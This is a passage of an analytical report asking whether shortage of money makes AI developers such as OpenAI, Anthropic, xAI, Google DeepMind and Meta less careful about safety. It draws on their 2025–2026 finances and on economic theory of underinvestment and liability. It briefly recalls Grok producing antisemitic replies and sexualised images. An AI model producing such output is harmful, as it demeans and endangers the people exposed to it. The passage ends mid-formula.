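# Does shortage of money make AI developers less safe? Comparing cash-rich and cash-constrained companies

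## The question and the companies compared

AI developers are the companies that train large AI models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. This work costs each leading developer billions of dollars a year, mostly for chips and data centres. The leading American developers have paid for it in two ways. Google DeepMind and the AI division of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, spend profits from large advertising businesses. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI relied on money from outside investors and made losses as they grew.

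All five companies publish rules for handling dangerous models, and outside experts have found fault with the safety practices of all five. What would help depends on whether a company compromises on safety because it needs money or for some other reason. If it needs money, it should become safer as it gets richer, and it would make sense for regulators to watch it most closely when its cash runs low. If the cause is ambition, rivalry, or a belief that the danger is small, more money will change little and might only let the company move faster.

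One company's conduct cannot show whether a shortage of money makes AI developers less safe. Suppose a developer gives its testers one week with a new model instead of the usual four. It may need the revenue from an early launch, but its managers may also fear that a rival will launch first, think the last three weeks of testing never reveal anything, or have planned the schedule badly. An outsider who sees only the shorter test cannot tell which reason applies. Public statements don't help much either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine AI companies, found that leaders' reassuring messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from how those companies do business and what they want from lawmakers.

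The same index contains an example of this difficulty. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to stop work unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, and some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. A company has good reason to worry about competitors if it must sell its product to survive, but also if it has plenty of money and badly wants to win.

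It is therefore useful to compare these companies with developers that do not need outside money. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* illustrates the contrast. Asked whether he felt pushed to make money through means such as advertising, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that the lab felt no "immediate pressure" to make hasty decisions. OpenAI, meanwhile, was testing advertisements and projecting a loss of $14 billion for 2026. Hassabis was talking about revenue, not safety, but similar reasoning applies to safety, since a lab that can do without this quarter's sales can wait for its test results. If such a lab turns out to take the same safety shortcuts as OpenAI, the need for money starts to look like a poor explanation for them.

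Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division are *parent-backed developers*, meaning a larger business funds them from its profits. OpenAI and Anthropic are *independent developers*, meaning they grew on money from outside investors. xAI was also an independent developer until it joined the rocket company SpaceX in February 2026.

### The five developers

**Google DeepMind.** Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and sold it to Google four years later. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns and funds it. Its main product is the Gemini family of models, which Google offers through its search engine, assistant app and cloud service. According to Axios's summary of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, he sold the lab knowing that staying in the AI race would depend on being able to keep paying for it. He then spent years trying to separate the lab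 from Google. He and Suleyman recruited the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards a spin-out, and lawyers and bankers spent three years trying to persuade Google, without success.

**Meta's AI division.** Mark Zuckerberg founded and controls Meta. Alexandr Wang, the company's chief AI officer, leads its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which released the first of its Muse models in April 2026 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*). Advertising on Meta's social networks funds the division, but the company also wants AI to earn money. MediaPost's *Meta Launches AI Model To Power Digital Assistants* (2026) lists subscriptions to the newer Muse Wonder at $20 to $100 a month. The stakes are high despite Meta's wealth. Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, that he had committed $100 billion or more before anyone had seen the models, and Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute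 call and a memo*, reports that Meta's finance chief warned failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Meta also overhauled its AI staff when it created the division, so its earlier safety record partly reflects the work of other people.

**OpenAI.** Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. It added a for-profit business in 2019, which it now describes as a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. A public benefit corporation has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' interests against the public good. OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions and charges other companies for access to its models. Its largest early backer was Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and took a 27% stake in the reorganised company (Fortune, 2025). Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and can decide by itself to fund it, but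 Microsoft is an investor in OpenAI, not its parent company. OpenAI needed nearly a year of reportedly tense negotiation with Microsoft to complete a reorganisation that observers thought critical to raising more capital. It now plans to sell shares to the public, in 2027 or sooner according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026).

**Anthropic.** Seven former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a company that put safety more clearly first. It sells access to its Claude models, mainly to businesses. It too is a public benefit corporation, and its founders and a separate trust keep most of the formal control (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Private investors funded its growth until 19 November 2026, when it listed on the stock market and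 ended the day worth $1.75 trillion. It now faces shareholders who want profits from a technology its own leaders call an existential threat (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, described the pull between safety and progress as one of the company's "central tensions".

**xAI.** Musk started xAI in 2023, after falling out with OpenAI, which he had helped to found. Its product is the chatbot Grok, and it also came to own the social network X. By early 2026 it had billions of dollars of debt and scant revenue, much of it from Musk's other companies, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). SpaceX, which Musk also runs, then bought it (O'Brien, 2026). *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reports the company's first name change, in July, and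 *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) covers a further change, to SpaceXSI, which Musk announced in October. This comparison uses the older name for clarity because it spans all these changes. Of the five companies, only xAI has moved from outside funding to a corporate parent while people were watching its safety record.

### The hypothesis, and what counts as a lapse

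The simple hypothesis is that a shortage of money causes AI developers to have more safety lapses. If it is right, OpenAI, Anthropic and the old xAI should have more lapses, or worse ones, than Google DeepMind and Meta. Lapses at any one developer should also become more common when its money runs short and rarer when new money arrives. Similar records in the two groups would count against the hypothesis, and a worse record at Google DeepMind and Meta would be stronger evidence against it.

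A *safety lapse* is a documented failure to do what a developer promised, what the law required or what its peers ordinarily do to prevent harm. The definition includes peer practice because otherwise a developer that promised nothing, in a country with no relevant law, could never commit a lapse. It excludes incidents in which a model does damage despite the usual precautions, because these, though important, do not show that anybody neglected safety.

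Much of the evidence comes from two kinds of document. A *safety framework* is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A *system card*, which some companies call a model card, is published with a model and reports its safety tests. Comparing the two gives a rough check on whether the developer followed its own rules, but both documents have weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute found that the five companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Without a numerical threshold, it is hard to tell whether a company has broken a rule.

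Lapses come in several kinds, and they do not all save money in the same way.

- **Skipped or shortened tests.** These fit the hypothesis best, because tests use up staff and computing time and delay sales. The index's reviewers found that xAI had no test data on whether its models could do AI research themselves. They also advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model widely inside the company before doing so, rather than afterwards.
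- **Late or missing system cards.** A card costs very little next to the model it describes, so poverty alone is an odd excuse for not having one. A rushed launch is a more plausible route from money to a missing card, but a company can rush for other reasons. While the card is missing, the public is using a model whose safety tests no outsider can check.
- **Weakened promises.** The pause pledges belong here. Strictly, a developer that rewrites a promise before the day comes to keep it has broken nothing. It still makes sense to count the change as a lapse if the new wording permits what the old wording ruled out. Otherwise the cheapest way to a clean record would be to promise less.
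- **Harmful products left in use.** Withdrawing a popular feature costs revenue and users. Grok is the obvious candidate: Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) recalls its antisemitic replies and sexualised images. In a case like this the first bad output matters less than what the company does once it knows.

### What a fair comparison needs

A tenants' association might suspect that landlords skip the yearly boiler check because they are short of money. To test this, it could compare landlords who have large mortgages with landlords who own their houses outright. The outright owners are the *comparison group*, people who resemble the ones under suspicion but lack the supposed cause. Even if the landlords with mortgages skip twice as many checks, money may have nothing to do with it. Many of them may be new to the business, and new landlords tend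 both to have large mortgages and to be unsure of the rules. Inexperience would then be a *confounder*, something that affects both the landlords' finances and their record on boilers, and so can produce a false link between the two. For an AI developer, a confounder is anything that affects both its finances and its safety record.

The association would learn more from an accident. A water main bursts and floods the cellars on one side of a street, leaving the landlords there with repair bills that no insurer will cover. Nobody chose which side flooded, and there is no reason to think those landlords were more careless to begin with. If they start skipping boiler checks while their neighbours across the road keep doing them, shortage of money is very likely the reason. This is a *natural experiment*, in which circumstances, not a researcher, expose some subjects and not others to a cause,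 roughly as a lottery would.

The five AI developers' finances seem to result more from their founders' choices than from circumstances outside their control. Hassabis knowingly chose a rich parent company. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they cared about safety, and leaving meant they needed investors. Concern for safety is therefore a confounder that could hide the effect the hypothesis predicts. If the people who care most about safety are the ones who start their own companies, independent developers could look as careful as Google DeepMind even though lack of money was making them less careful than they would otherwise have been. DeepMind's position was also slightly outside its founders' control, since it stayed inside Google against their wishes.

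So the comparison can carry weight only if three conditions hold.

1. **The two groups really differ in their access to money.** Making a loss is not the same as being short of money, so long as investors are happy to cover the loss. And the warning from Meta's finance chief suggests that people inside a very profitable company can feel financial pressure too.
2. **The same measure of lapses applies to both groups.** The Future of Life Institute relied on public material such as model cards, along with companies' answers to a survey. A developer that publishes a lot gives critics more to find fault with, while one that publishes little may look better than it is, unless the graders mark it down for silence.
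3. **Nothing else that matters differs between the groups.** This is asking a lot of five companies with such different founders and histories. With only two or three developers on each side, one unusual company can also decide the result, and xAI is unusual in several ways.

Later sections test each of these conditions, beginning with the money.

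## Which developers were short of money, and when

The finances of parent-backed and independent developers looked very different in 2025, but much less so by the end of 2026. By then Anthropic had more cash than Meta, xAI belonged to a company that had just turned a profit, and Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than they took in. Only OpenAI was still clearly an independent developer making heavy losses, though it had raised a record sum from investors earlier in the year.

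### What the figures measure

News reports use several similar-sounding figures to describe a company's finances, and some can be negative while others are positive. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, they range from a loss of $80.7 billion to a gain of $3.9 billion.

An *operating loss* is the amount by which a business's running costs exceed its revenue, before interest, tax and changes in the value of investments. Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about four cents for every dollar of revenue.

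A *net loss* also includes interest, tax and changes in value, and Anthropic's was $80.7 billion. Nearly all of the difference came from convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) explains that the notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and that the company had to record the increase as a loss. Anthropic paid out no cash as a result, and the loss grew because investors valued the company more highly, so the net loss is a very poor guide to whether Anthropic was short of money.

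*Free cash flow* is cash from operations minus spending on buildings and equipment such as data centres. People often call negative free cash flow *cash burn*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document Anthropic filed before its stock market listing, gives the company's cash flow for the half-year as plus $3.9 billion. A company can have positive cash flow while making an operating loss because some costs, such as pay in shares, use no cash, and some customers pay in advance.

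*Cash in hand* normally includes investments that a company can sell quickly. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Williams (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger reserves at the end of June.

The last figure is *commitments*, the future payments a company has contracted to make. Anthropic's came to $895.4 billion by early November, nearly all for computing power and the buildings that house it. Most of this has not yet affected its profits or cash, but Anthropic will have to pay whether or not it finds enough customers.

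OpenAI's loss and cash burn figures for the first quarter of 2026 also differed widely. *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information, gives a net loss of $21.3 billion, an operating loss of $9.3 billion and a cash burn of $3.7 billion. The operating loss was about two and a half times the cash burn, so it would greatly overstate how fast OpenAI was using up its cash.

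Companies also publish an *adjusted* operating loss, which leaves out costs of their choosing. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) puts OpenAI's at $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Other reports give $13.5 billion for the same quarter because they include $2.6 billion of pay in shares, a cost also reported in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

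### OpenAI's search for money

OpenAI's losses are far larger than Anthropic's. Zitron (2026) published figures from OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. They show revenue of $13.1 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development, almost as much as its operating loss.

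OpenAI spent much more than it earned in 2025, but that does not mean it was short of money. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) notes that its revenue beat its target of $10 billion, and investors kept providing the money to cover the gap. Early in 2026 it closed a funding round of $122 billion, the largest any private company had raised, at a valuation of $852 billion. By the end of March it had more than $73 billion in cash and securities, up from $40 billion in December. The balance rose by much less than $122 billion, so much of the new money had apparently not yet arrived.

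OpenAI's position then got worse. In June it expected to burn $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. By December it expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 (Dina 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). The two-year total hardly changed, but OpenAI needs about $20 billion of it sooner. If no new money had come in after March, its $73 billion would have shrunk to about $32 billion by the end of 2026, which would not last through 2027. Later instalments of the $122 billion have presumably raised that figure, but OpenAI still has to keep raising money.

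OpenAI has struggled to raise money. *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (The News International, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI set out around September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Too few investors wanted to buy, so it cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It had secured about $11 billion by the start of December and gave investors more time to commit the rest, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). One financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy clients were interested. Borrowing is also expensive for OpenAI because the major agencies have not given it a credit rating.

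### Anthropic's loss and its listing

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, its only profitable quarter in seven, and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. The causes of the loss suggest that Anthropic's finances were not getting worse. In the filing that Rijo quotes, Anthropic mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches donations. The donation charges used no cash, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

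The computing bill does show a shortage of computing power, rather than money. Anthropic was paying significantly more for this capacity than it pays under its long-term contracts, presumably because it needed more than it had reserved. A developer with plenty of cash can still have too little computing power to serve its customers, train its next model and run its safety tests all at once, so it could drop a safety test even when it isn't short of money.

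Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees from its November listing and a private share sale, more than three times the $34 billion that OpenAI spent in the whole of 2025. Early reports, such as Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026), put the listing's proceeds at just over $81.3 billion. According to Anthropic (2026), the banks running the listing then used their option to buy more shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. In the private sale, seven technology companies bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price.

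How long that lasts depends on what Anthropic has committed to pay. MarketWatch reports that the company must pay $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027, $447.5 billion by the end of 2030 and the remainder by 2045. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. Together with the proceeds of the listing, this would cover the first year's payments more than three times over, but not the payments up to 2030. Williams warns that Anthropic could struggle to meet those if its revenue stops growing fast.

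Anthropic is not short of money today, but it has strong reasons to keep sales growing. This complicates the whole comparison, because a manager may rush out a model for financial reasons even when the company can pay its bills, for example because it has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

### The parent companies

Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but had a free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). The two figures differ because they count the cost of data centres at different times. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on buildings and equipment during the quarter, all of which is subtracted from its free cash flow for that quarter. The cost is deducted from operating profit gradually, over the years in which Alphabet expects to use what it bought.

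For the same reason, comparing OpenAI's operating loss with Alphabet's operating profit is misleading. OpenAI has rented much of its computing power. In 2025 it paid or owed Microsoft $17.2 billion, about half of its total costs, and rent counts as a cost immediately. If OpenAI had built the same capacity, it would have reported a smaller operating loss at first and higher spending on equipment. Alphabet would still be far richer, but part of the gap between them comes from accounting.

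Alphabet now also pays for its expansion with investors' money. It raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, and it expects its capital spending to rise from $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027. But it can raise money more easily than OpenAI can. Alphabet raised more than four times the sum OpenAI has been struggling to raise, and if investors lost patience, it could build fewer data centres and rely on its profits.

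Meta's free cash flow was also negative in the third quarter, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). Its shares fell 7% after it announced its results, a sign that investors dislike the spending. But Meta had more than $82 billion in cash and securities and could borrow in the bond market. It is also creating a new class of shares, which it could sell without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. The finance chief's warning about the cost of failure suggests more worry about wasting money than about running out of it.

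SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is harder to judge. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported an operating profit of $2.79 billion in the third quarter, after a small loss in the second. The connectivity business, mostly the Starlink satellite internet service, produced $2.37 billion of that. The AI and rocket businesses together contributed the other $0.4 billion or so, and the AI segment's result could be higher or lower than that, depending on how the rocket business did.

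Much of the AI segment's revenue has little to do with xAI's models. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) describes the segment as a business that builds data centres and rents their computing power to other companies. Its customers include Anthropic and Google. Of the segment's $7.56 billion in revenue, $538 million came from advertising and $7.02 billion from "solutions and infrastructure", according to *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026). SpaceX attributes the segment's growth mainly to new cloud contracts, its purchase of the coding tool Cursor and wider use of Grok. It therefore earned at most $7.02 billion from renting out computing power, and probably much less.

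The segment also spent $16.4 billion on buildings and equipment in the quarter, more than twice its revenue. SpaceX can afford this for now because its stock market listing in June raised $85.7 billion. But it planned total capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter, so it may need investors again soon.

The two groups are financially linked. Google was one of the seven companies that bought Anthropic's shares privately, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud service. Some of the money Anthropic raised from investors will therefore go to Google DeepMind's parent company.

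The table gives the main figures. For xAI and the parent-backed developers, most of these figures describe the parent company, which decides how much of its money the AI developer gets.

| Developer | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Cash and new money | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Revenue $13.1bn; operating loss $20.9bn | Revenue $10bn; operating loss $13.5bn | Over $73bn in March 2026; about $11bn of a $20bn round secured by December | Zitron, Dina, 龙, Faisal |
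| Anthropic | Revenue about $2.5bn in the first nine months; operating loss in every quarter | Revenue $17.0bn; operating loss $0.6bn | $131bn before its listing; about $117.6bn from the listing and private sale | MarketWatch, Rijo, Mowshowitz, Anthropic |
| xAI (SpaceX from February 2026) | Revenue $0.8bn in the third quarter, for the businesses now in SpaceX's AI segment | AI segment revenue $7.6bn; operating profit of all SpaceX $2.8bn | $85.7bn from SpaceX's listing in June 2026 | EconoTimes, Gerut, Inquisitr |
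| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Operating profit about $31bn in the third quarter | Operating profit $40.6bn; free cash flow minus $9.1bn | $84.8bn from a share sale in June 2026 | Gerut |
| Meta's AI division (Meta) | Profitable, with positive free cash flow | Profitable, with negative free cash flow | Over $82bn in cash and securities | Phillips |

### Losing money and being constrained

A company is *financially constrained* when it must forgo worthwhile spending because it cannot get money at a reasonable price. The table does not measure this directly. Showing that a company is constrained requires knowing what it wanted to spend, what it tried to raise and what happened.

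Economists have long had trouble telling which companies are financially constrained. One popular approach was to look for companies whose investment rose and fell with their own cash flow, on the reasoning that a company able to borrow freely would not need to wait for its own cash before building a factory. Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales tested this approach in *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?* (1997). They took 49 American manufacturers that earlier researchers had classified as constrained and read what the companies' managers had written about their funding each year.

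In about 85% of cases, Kaplan and Zingales found no sign that the company would have had difficulty paying for more investment. Investment followed cash flow most closely at the companies that seemed least constrained, the reverse of what the method assumes. The earlier researchers disputed how Kaplan and Zingales had sorted the companies. Still, the study is a good reason to distrust any label based on accounts alone.

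Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist tested five common measures of financial constraint in *Do Measures of Financial Constraints Measure Financial Constraints?* (2016). Two were simply whether a company pays dividends and whether it has a credit rating. The other three were formulas that combine facts such as a company's size, age and debts.

One test used increases in American states' taxes on company profits. Interest payments reduce a company's taxable profit, so a higher tax rate gives companies that can borrow a reason to borrow more. Publicly traded companies that the measures labelled constrained had no trouble borrowing more. Many also sold shares and paid the money out to their shareholders, which a company short of money would be unlikely to do. Privately held companies, especially small ones, and publicly traded companies with poor credit ratings did behave as if they were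 constrained.

OpenAI's lack of a credit rating is therefore weak evidence by itself that it is financially constrained, since having no rating is one of the five measures that failed. OpenAI is also privately held, which suggests a constraint, but a company that can raise $122 billion is very different from the small private firms that struggled most in the study. Its recent search for money is better evidence, because investors turned down a request for funding.

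Even that evidence has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI was asking a very high price. The $1.25 trillion valuation it sought is nearly 50% more than the $852 billion that investors accepted earlier in the year, and two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to list below $1.25 trillion. A company that cannot get its asking price may still be able to raise money at a lower one. Second, OpenAI's spending rose. A constrained company should be giving things up, and outsiders cannot see what, if anything, OpenAI has given up.

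### A dated classification

A developer's access to money can change within months, so any safety lapse should be compared with the developer's finances at the time. The strict definition of "constrained" is too demanding for outsiders to apply, so the classification below uses a looser one. A developer counts as constrained if it or its parent tried to raise money for its plans and could not get it on roughly the terms it asked for. It counts as unconstrained if it had ample cash or had recently raised a large sum easily. The classification is doubtful where the evidence is thin or mixed.

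| Developer | Period | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 to August 2026 | Unconstrained | Investors covered its losses and agreed to a record $122bn round |
| OpenAI | From September 2026 | Constrained | Investors would not supply $30bn, and it had not filled a smaller round by December |
| Anthropic | 2025 to April 2026 | Doubtful | It made steady losses and its revenue was much smaller, but investors kept funding it |
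| Anthropic | From May 2026 | Unconstrained | It raised $65bn in May and far more in November |
| xAI | 2025 to May 2026 | Doubtful | It had large debts and little revenue until SpaceX, itself not yet listed, took it over |
| xAI | From June 2026 | Unconstrained | SpaceX's listing raised $85.7bn |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 and 2026 | Unconstrained | Alphabet made large profits and raised money easily |
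| Meta's AI division | 2025 and 2026 | Unconstrained | Meta made large profits and had ample cash |

OpenAI since September and xAI before the takeover are the two likely cases of real constraint. The OpenAI classification is the least secure, because it would be doubtful under the strict definition. Bloomberg called xAI's merger a lifeline, but a rescue by a company with the same controlling owner doesn't prove that other investors had refused to help. If both judgments are right, the independent developers were constrained for only part of the period, and never all at once. A safety lapse at OpenAI in the spring of 2026, for example, happened while it had enough cash to cover more than a year of spending.

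## What economic theory predicts about money and safety

Economists have described three ways in which a shortage of money can make a company less careful and two in which having plenty can, so a company that is short of money will not necessarily be less safe than a rich one. Some of these effects depend on cash, and others on debt, sales or the company's total value. Two developers that both look poor may therefore have quite different reasons to take care.

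In a hypothetical case, an AI developer can run a $50 million safety test before releasing a model. Without the test, the model may fail later and cost the company money in refunds, lawsuits and lost customers. The test reduces the *expected loss*, which is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability, by $80 million. A company with ready money runs the test because it comes out $30 million ahead on average.

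### When cash is scarce

Now suppose the company has almost run out of cash. It needs every dollar for salaries and computing power, so a dollar today is worth as much to it as two dollars next year. It counts the cost of the test as $100 million, which is more than the $80 million it would save later, so it skips the test.

This assumes, as Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1993) did in *Risk Management*, that money from outside costs a company more than money it generates itself. Using figures typical of large American businesses, Bolton, Chen and Wang estimated in *A Unified Theory of Tobin's q, Corporate Investment, Financing, and Risk Management* that an extra dollar is worth about $1 to a company with plenty of cash and about $1.70 to one that has run out but can still sell new shares. If running out means closing down, an extra dollar can be worth as much as $30.

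The developer in the example would skip the test if it valued an extra dollar at more than $1.60, so the company that values one at $1.70 would skip it. But a company that has just sold new shares values an extra dollar at only about $1.06 in the same model, so it would run the test.

The timing of the loss also matters. If the model failed while the company was still short of cash, the company would count the loss double too. It would then compare $100 million with $160 million and run the test. A shortage of cash therefore most discourages precautions whose benefits come slowly. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, argue that spending on workers' safety has benefits that build up over years and are hard to measure because serious accidents are rare. The same is true of tests for rare but disastrous failures of an AI model.

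Debt can lead to the same result even when cash is easy to get. *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (Myers, 1976) gave the classic account of this *underinvestment*, in which a company passes up spending that would more than pay for itself. Suppose the developer owes its lenders $40 million more than it could otherwise repay. The first $40 million of the test's $80 million benefit would then go to the lenders. Shareholders would pay $50 million for the test and gain only $40 million, so they refuse. They invest only if V > I + P, where V is the value of the investment, I is its cost and P is the payment promised to lenders.

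Lenders might try to solve this with a contract that requires managers to make every worthwhile investment. Myers thought this wouldn't work, because outsiders usually have to rely on the managers' own estimate of what an investment is worth, and managers who don't want to invest can give a low estimate. Safety tests would be especially easy to undervalue in this way. His argument applies better to a developer with heavy debts, as xAI had before SpaceX bought it, than to one that raised its money by selling shares.

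A division of a rich company can also be short of cash, because head office can give it a tight budget. Cohn and Wardlaw cite the 2005 explosion that killed 15 workers at a Texas City refinery owned by BP, one of the world's largest oil companies. American investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

### When a company has little to lose

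In the next version of the example, the danger is to other people. The untested model has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and the test would remove that risk. The expected harm is $200 million, four times the $50 million cost of the test. If the law makes the company pay for all the damage, a company with more than $10 billion runs the test. A company with only $1 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million, and it skips the test. It may be able to afford the test easily, but other people would bear most of the harm.

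Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*, because a court can't make it pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident costing $100,000 as if it cost $30,000. A careful company would choose its spending on care, x, to minimize x + p(x)L, where p(x) is the chance of an accident after that spending and L is what the company would have to pay. When its assets limit L, extra care saves it less. Companies with very few assets take no care, and care then rises with assets. In the example, the test is worth paying for only if the company has at least $2.5 billion to lose.

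The company's incentive to run the test also depends on the legal rule. Under *strict liability* a company pays for any harm it causes, but under *negligence* it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose the test only halves the risk, from 2% to 1%, and the company has $3 billion. Under strict liability, the test saves it an expected $30 million (1% of $3 billion), which is less than the test costs. Under negligence, running the test frees it from liability and saves it an expected $60 million (2% of $3 billion), so it runs the test. This is why Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence.

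Insurance could cover harm that a company can't afford to pay for, but companies with the fewest assets have the least reason to buy it. Full cover against the original 2% risk would cost $200 million at a fair price, and $180 million of that would pay for harm the $1 billion company would not otherwise have had to pay for. Governments can instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, noted that such rules may make companies more careful but may also shut out some poorer ones that ought to be allowed to operate.

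The main objection to Shavell's result is that he assumed care takes only effort, like watching the road, and leaves the company's assets untouched. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, looked at care that costs money and found that a company facing possible bankruptcy may take too little care or too much. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain why. Victims can't claim money the company has already spent on care, so each dollar of care costs it slightly less than a dollar, with a discount equal to the chance of an accident. In the example, the discount is at most two cents per dollar, or $1 million on the whole test, so a company that counts only $20 million of harm still skips the test. The objection matters much more where accidents are likely.

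A loss-making company can have a lot to lose, because its owners can lose the value of their shares as well as the company's cash. OpenAI was worth many times $10 billion in 2026, so it had good reason to take full account of a potential $10 billion harm. Shavell's mechanism fits a small start-up better than any of the five large developers. It could still matter for a harm big enough to ruin an independent developer but not Alphabet or Meta. It would apply to every company for a catastrophe costing tens of trillions of dollars, because none could pay for the damage.

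How a company raises money may also affect how careful it is. In *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, Che and Spier (2008) found that entrepreneurs who borrow from lenders with first claim on the company's assets have more reason to take precautions than those who raise the same amount by selling shares to outsiders. By this reasoning, developers that grew by selling shares have less reason to be careful than if they had borrowed this way. But Che and Spier also found that entrepreneurs would take on more of this kind of debt than is good for society.

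### When the owners have almost nothing left

A company close to failure may also take risks on purpose. Suppose the developer owes its lenders $1 billion, due next year, and can choose between two plans. If it runs the test and launches carefully, it will be worth $900 million, and the lenders will take all of it. If it skips the test and rushes out a more ambitious product, it has a one-in-five chance of being worth $2 billion and will otherwise be worth $400 million.

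| | Careful launch | Rushed launch, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $900m | $720m |
| Lenders receive | $900m | $520m |
| Owners receive | $0 | $200m |

The rushed launch is worse for the company as a whole, but the owners prefer it because they keep $1 billion if it succeeds, while the lenders bear the loss if it fails. Jensen and Meckling (1976) compared this to playing poker on borrowed money with very little of your own to lose. They expected lenders to see the danger and either charge more or attach conditions to the loan. But conditions that protected the lenders completely would have to cover almost every decision the company makes.

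This mechanism requires debt, or another fixed payment that comes before the owners' share. Without the $1 billion loan, the owners would keep everything and choose the careful launch. A developer funded by shareholders can therefore lose money for years without any reason to gamble. Long-term contracts for computing power are more like debt, so Anthropic's commitments could give its owners a reason to gamble if its revenue collapsed.

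Bolton, Chen and Wang reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a company short of cash becomes more cautious about financial risk. In their model, the company would lose a valuable future if it ran out of money, so losing a dollar hurts it more than gaining one helps. The owners in Jensen and Meckling's model, by contrast, have hardly anything left to lose. In late 2026 OpenAI looked more like the company in Bolton and colleagues' model, since it struggled to raise money but investors still valued it at hundreds of billions of dollars. That is only partly reassuring, because the company in the model also cuts investment sharply when cash runs low, and the cuts could include safety tests.

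### When sales are booming

Suppose the test also delays the launch, and the company loses $300 million in profit as a result. Together with the $50 million for the test itself, the full cost is now $350 million. Even a company rich enough to take the whole $200 million of expected harm into account would skip the test.

Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, built a model of this problem. A company in their model chooses its output and its safety equipment to maximise

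p × q − κ × A − R × E

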